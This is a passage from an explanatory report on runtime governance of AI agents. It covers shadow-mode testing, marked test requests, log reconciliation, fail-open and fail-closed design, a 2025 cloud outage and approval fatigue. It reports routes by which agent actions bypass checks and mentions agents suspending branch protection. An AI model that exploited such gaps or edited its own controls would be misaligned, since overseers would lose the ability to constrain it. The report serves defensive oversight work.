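4. **Widen.** The rules extend to more actions once the organisation knows how much review work and how many incidents to expect.

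The first two stages rely on the distinction between mediation and enforcement explained in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). A control mediates if it is present when an agent acts and it evaluates the action. It enforces if it changes the outcome, for example by blocking or rewriting the action. A control in shadow mode mediates without enforcing. Tallam wants controls to be present even where they never block anything, because rules about sequences of actions depend on what the control observed earlier.

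In the Five-Plane architecture, one component with the full history of the task makes each decision, and existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry it out. Tallam built only the deciding component and tested it with simulated agents and enforcement points. It computed the right permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegating party had. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. These results show that the logic works and is fast, but not how many attacks the architecture would stop in a real company or how much legitimate work it would refuse.

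The main thing to measure in shadow mode is false denials, which are refusals of actions the organisation would have wanted to allow. Suppose the invented firm runs a new gateway rule in shadow mode for two weeks. The rule evaluates 10,000 calls and would have refused 60. Engineers examine all 60 and find that 45 were legitimate. If the other 15 were the only harmful calls, then

false-denial rate = 45 / 9,985 ≈ 0.45 per cent

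share of refusals that were wrong = 45 / 60 = 75 per cent.

The engineers would notice the second figure, even though the first looks harmless, because three out of four refusals would have been mistakes. The firm should correct the rule before using it to block anything.

Someone has to judge the individual cases to get these figures. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that block rates, and disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one, only identify cases worth examining. The firm also has to examine a sample of the allowed calls, because the 60 refusals don't include harmful calls the rule would have allowed.

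Two shadow trials in production show what this stage can find. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a checker that ran beside an existing rule-based system for 11 days and 30,204 calls. It flagged 157 calls that the old system had allowed and wrongly flagged 4 others. The developer reviewed all 4 and a sample of the 157, knowing what the checker had decided, so the accuracy is uncertain. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor that looks for fabricated text raised a false alarm on its first day because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field. The alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it within hours, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising another. This is good evidence about false alarms but little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a real fault.

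A shadow period should include at least one month-end, since some jobs run only then. But shadow mode provides no protection, and a few rules don't need a shadow period. A ban on agents deleting the production database has hardly any legitimate exceptions, so the firm could enforce it from the first day.

### A marked request for each chokepoint

The simplest way to test a control is to send a request that it must refuse and that does no harm if it gets through. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) begins every measurement this way. Its software continues only if the control refuses the request and the refusal appears in the log, because a control can be running without enforcing anything.

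The invented firm could use the tests below. Each request contains a marker, such as TEST-0417, so people can find it in the logs and won't mistake it for an attack.

| Chokepoint in the invented firm | Marked request | Result if the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Ask the agent to create an empty file outside its sandbox | No file appears, and the runtime logs a refusal |
| Tool gateway | Ask to delete the only row of a test table | The row remains, and the gateway logs a refusal |
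| Merge gate | Try to merge one line of text without approval | The main branch is unchanged, and the code host reports the missing approval |
| Deployment check | Submit a container that only prints the marker and has no attestation | The container never starts, and the deployment machine logs the reason |
| Network edge | Contact a website that the firm owns but has left off the allowlist | The website receives no visit, and the proxy logs a refusal |
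| Check inside the service | Use an agent's account to delete an empty test server | The server still exists, and the cloud provider logs a refusal |

The log entry matters because a different control may have stopped the request. If the gateway's rule is missing but its database account is read-only, the test row still survives. A firm that checked only the row would believe it had two working protections when it had one.

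The firm should also test routes that it believes it has closed, such as a direct connection from a laptop to the database. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 kinds of path an agent's action can take. One of their set-ups used the agent's own permission checks alongside a gateway from Microsoft. Of 15 scripted actions, all 7 tool calls went through a check, but the other 8 actions, including file writes, new processes and direct network connections, took effect without one.

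Toyoda and colleagues tested a control in the core of the operating system, which should do better because nearly every path passes through the core. It also missed 8 of the 15 actions, including all 7 tool calls, because it monitored only some of the events available to it. A control's position therefore limits how much it can catch, and only a test can show how much of that it achieves. The 15 actions used four of the 15 paths, so "8 of 15" isn't an estimate of how often agents escape checks in ordinary work.

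Every policy change calls for a new test. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) examined cases where a rule withdrawing an agent's access arrived but didn't reach every component that should apply it. In 18 of 20 runs, the agents kept making calls, and all 344 of these calls reached the tools. In 16 runs, a total of 145 changes to files and databases took effect. A refused test request is therefore stronger evidence that a new rule is being enforced than a message that a server has received it.

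### Comparing effects with decisions

Test requests cover only the routes that somebody thought of. The comparison of database and gateway logs described earlier can reveal others.

Suppose the invented firm's database accepts connections only from the gateway and the deployment machine. In one week, the database's log records 1,000 changes and the gateway's log records 970 decisions to allow a change, so 30 changes still need to be explained.

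| Explanation in the invented firm | Changes | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments that passed the merge gate | 22 | Match each one to its approval |
| An administrator's emergency access | 5 | Match each one to a recorded exception |
| A gateway entry that arrived late | 1 | Fix the delay |
| None found | 2 | Investigate |

The last two changes could mean that somebody copied a credential or only that the gateway failed to log two calls. Either way, the firm has found a fault that none of its test requests revealed.

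Subtracting the number of approved changes from the number of changes in the database gives only the minimum number that need explaining. With 1,000 changes in the database and 970 approved, the difference is 30. But if 12 of the approved changes failed in the database, only 958 approvals match a real change, and 42 changes need explaining. The firm should therefore match individual entries by a shared identifier. It should also look for refused requests that changed the data anyway. These are more serious than missing entries because the control recorded a refusal but didn't stop the change.

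The same method works for merges, using the weekly recalculation that Manji's study makes possible, and for deleted servers, where a firm can compare its cloud provider's list with its approved plans. Different people should administer the two logs, so that nobody can remove an entry from both. A hash chain helps, but Tallam found that a chain alone revealed only 88.2 per cent of single deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log, where no later record refers to the missing one. Adding a separate signed statement of the latest record raised the figure to 100 per cent.

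### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if actions go ahead while it is out of order, and fails closed if they stop. Failing closed is right when an unchecked action could do more damage than a delay, and failing open when the delay would do more harm and any damage from the action would be small or easy to undo.

PayPal chooses separately how to handle a failure in each part of its gateway for language models, which serves more than 12,000 developers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway rejects requests if the service that checks access is down. If a use case requires a check for sensitive data and that check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the prompt. If the metrics service fails, requests continue as normal. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last good version, which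 avoids both an outage and a gap in protection.

The invented firm could make its merge gate fail closed, because merges can usually wait. Deletions and permission changes should also stop if the gateway can't reach its policy decision point. Reads of harmless data could continue, provided the database still applies its own limits. The firm should not let dangerous actions fail open, even if outages are rare, because an attacker who knew about this would have a reason to cause an outage.

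### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's API requests pass through Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. The following account comes from Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full.

On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields arrived, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

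Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off-switch for the new check, and it took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in the large us-central1 region so many restarting servers contacted the same database that they overloaded it. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Published durations of the outage differ because they measure different things. Google's preliminary report, in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives three hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives 7 hours and 27 minutes, the time until Google marked the incident resolved.

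The outage affected Gmail, Google Drive, Spotify and some Cloudflare services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. However, Google said the fault did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, as BTW Media's *one policy every region* reports.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised several remedies:

- It would separate the checks and make them fail open, so that Service Control could still serve requests when one check failed.
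- It would spread policy data gradually, with time to detect problems, even where the business wanted it everywhere at once.
- New features in critical programs would be off by default.
- Restarting servers would wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again.
- Its monitoring and communications would keep working when Google Cloud did not. The first public notice had taken about an hour because the status page was down too.

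The first remedy suits quotas because an hour of excess use does little harm. It would be a poor choice for checking who may delete a database. Google's report doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The outage shows why it is risky to send everything agents do through one chokepoint. If every check in the invented firm relied on a single policy decision point and failed closed, an outage of three working hours would hold up about 750 of the week's 10,000 actions. If only the gateway failed, it would hold up about 375. The firm can reduce the risk by giving each enforcement point a copy of the last good rules. It should also try each new policy on a few agents first, since Google released its code in stages but sent the data that triggered the fault everywhere at once.

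### Changing rules and granting exceptions

Whoever can edit a rule can also bypass it, as Bashi's agents did when they suspended branch protection, so no agent should have an account that can edit rules. At PayPal, platform administrators can set policy for the whole company, while other administrators can set it only for their own business units. Sasidharan and colleagues describe approvals for changes that business units propose, and an audit record of changes. The invented firm could go further and require a second person to approve any change that loosens a rule.

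Emergencies need a faster procedure. Suppose the gateway refuses a command that an engineer needs to restore a failed database at two in the morning. Without an official exception, the engineer may switch the gateway off or use an old password. An exception should state:

- the rule it suspends, and for which account and resource
- the reason and the person who approved it
- the time it ends, such as one hour later
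- the person who will review it on the next working day.

The system should end the exception automatically, because a tired engineer may forget to. Tallam applies this to all delegated authority, so every grant expires and longer work requires renewals that appear in the audit record. The review should compare the actions taken with the stated reason and decide whether the rule needs to change.

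The emergency procedure must also work when the control is down. If only the gateway can grant exceptions, nobody can get one when it fails. The firm also needs a separate way to stop agents, like OpenAI's central halt, and should test both the emergency procedure and the halt during a quiet period.

### Approval fatigue

NIST warns about the habit of clicking "allow", which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe.

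A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default.

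The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier tests, Anthropic found that it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes.

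The wording of the request probably matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect (some reports involved both). A request that says "this will permanently delete 4,000 orders" lets a person judge the effect before approving it. People also seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of those, although some rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach.

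Code review shows a similar but less certain trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code.

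*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often, so more experience doesn't always mean less oversight. Relying on interruptions may work for someone watching an agent edit code, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

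The invented firm should therefore ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for actions a person can judge. It can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a marked request that they should refuse, with the real action disabled. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals.

### Signs of decay

Controls usually weaken through many small changes, each with a reasonable excuse. The invented firm could check for these signs every month.

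| Sign | How the firm would notice | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising exceptions | More exceptions are open than last month, or people keep renewing the same one | A rule blocks normal work |
| New unlisted tools | Agents' configuration files name tools that aren't in the gateway's register | The approved route is slow or lacks something people need |
| Approvals faster than reading allows | Someone approves a 600-line change in two minutes, or five lines a second | Fatigue, or an agent using the reviewer's account |
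| Broader standing permissions | More users let agents run any command | Too many permission requests |
| More unexplained changes | The weekly comparison leaves 12 instead of 2 | A new route, or a fault in the logs |
| Overdue tests | Nobody has sent a control its marked request since the last update | The control has no active owner |

Broader permissions are already common. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approves shell commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

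Tightening the rule is often the wrong response to these signs. If engineers have renewed the same exception three times, the firm should find out what work the exception allows, then either build a narrow tool for that work or change the rule.
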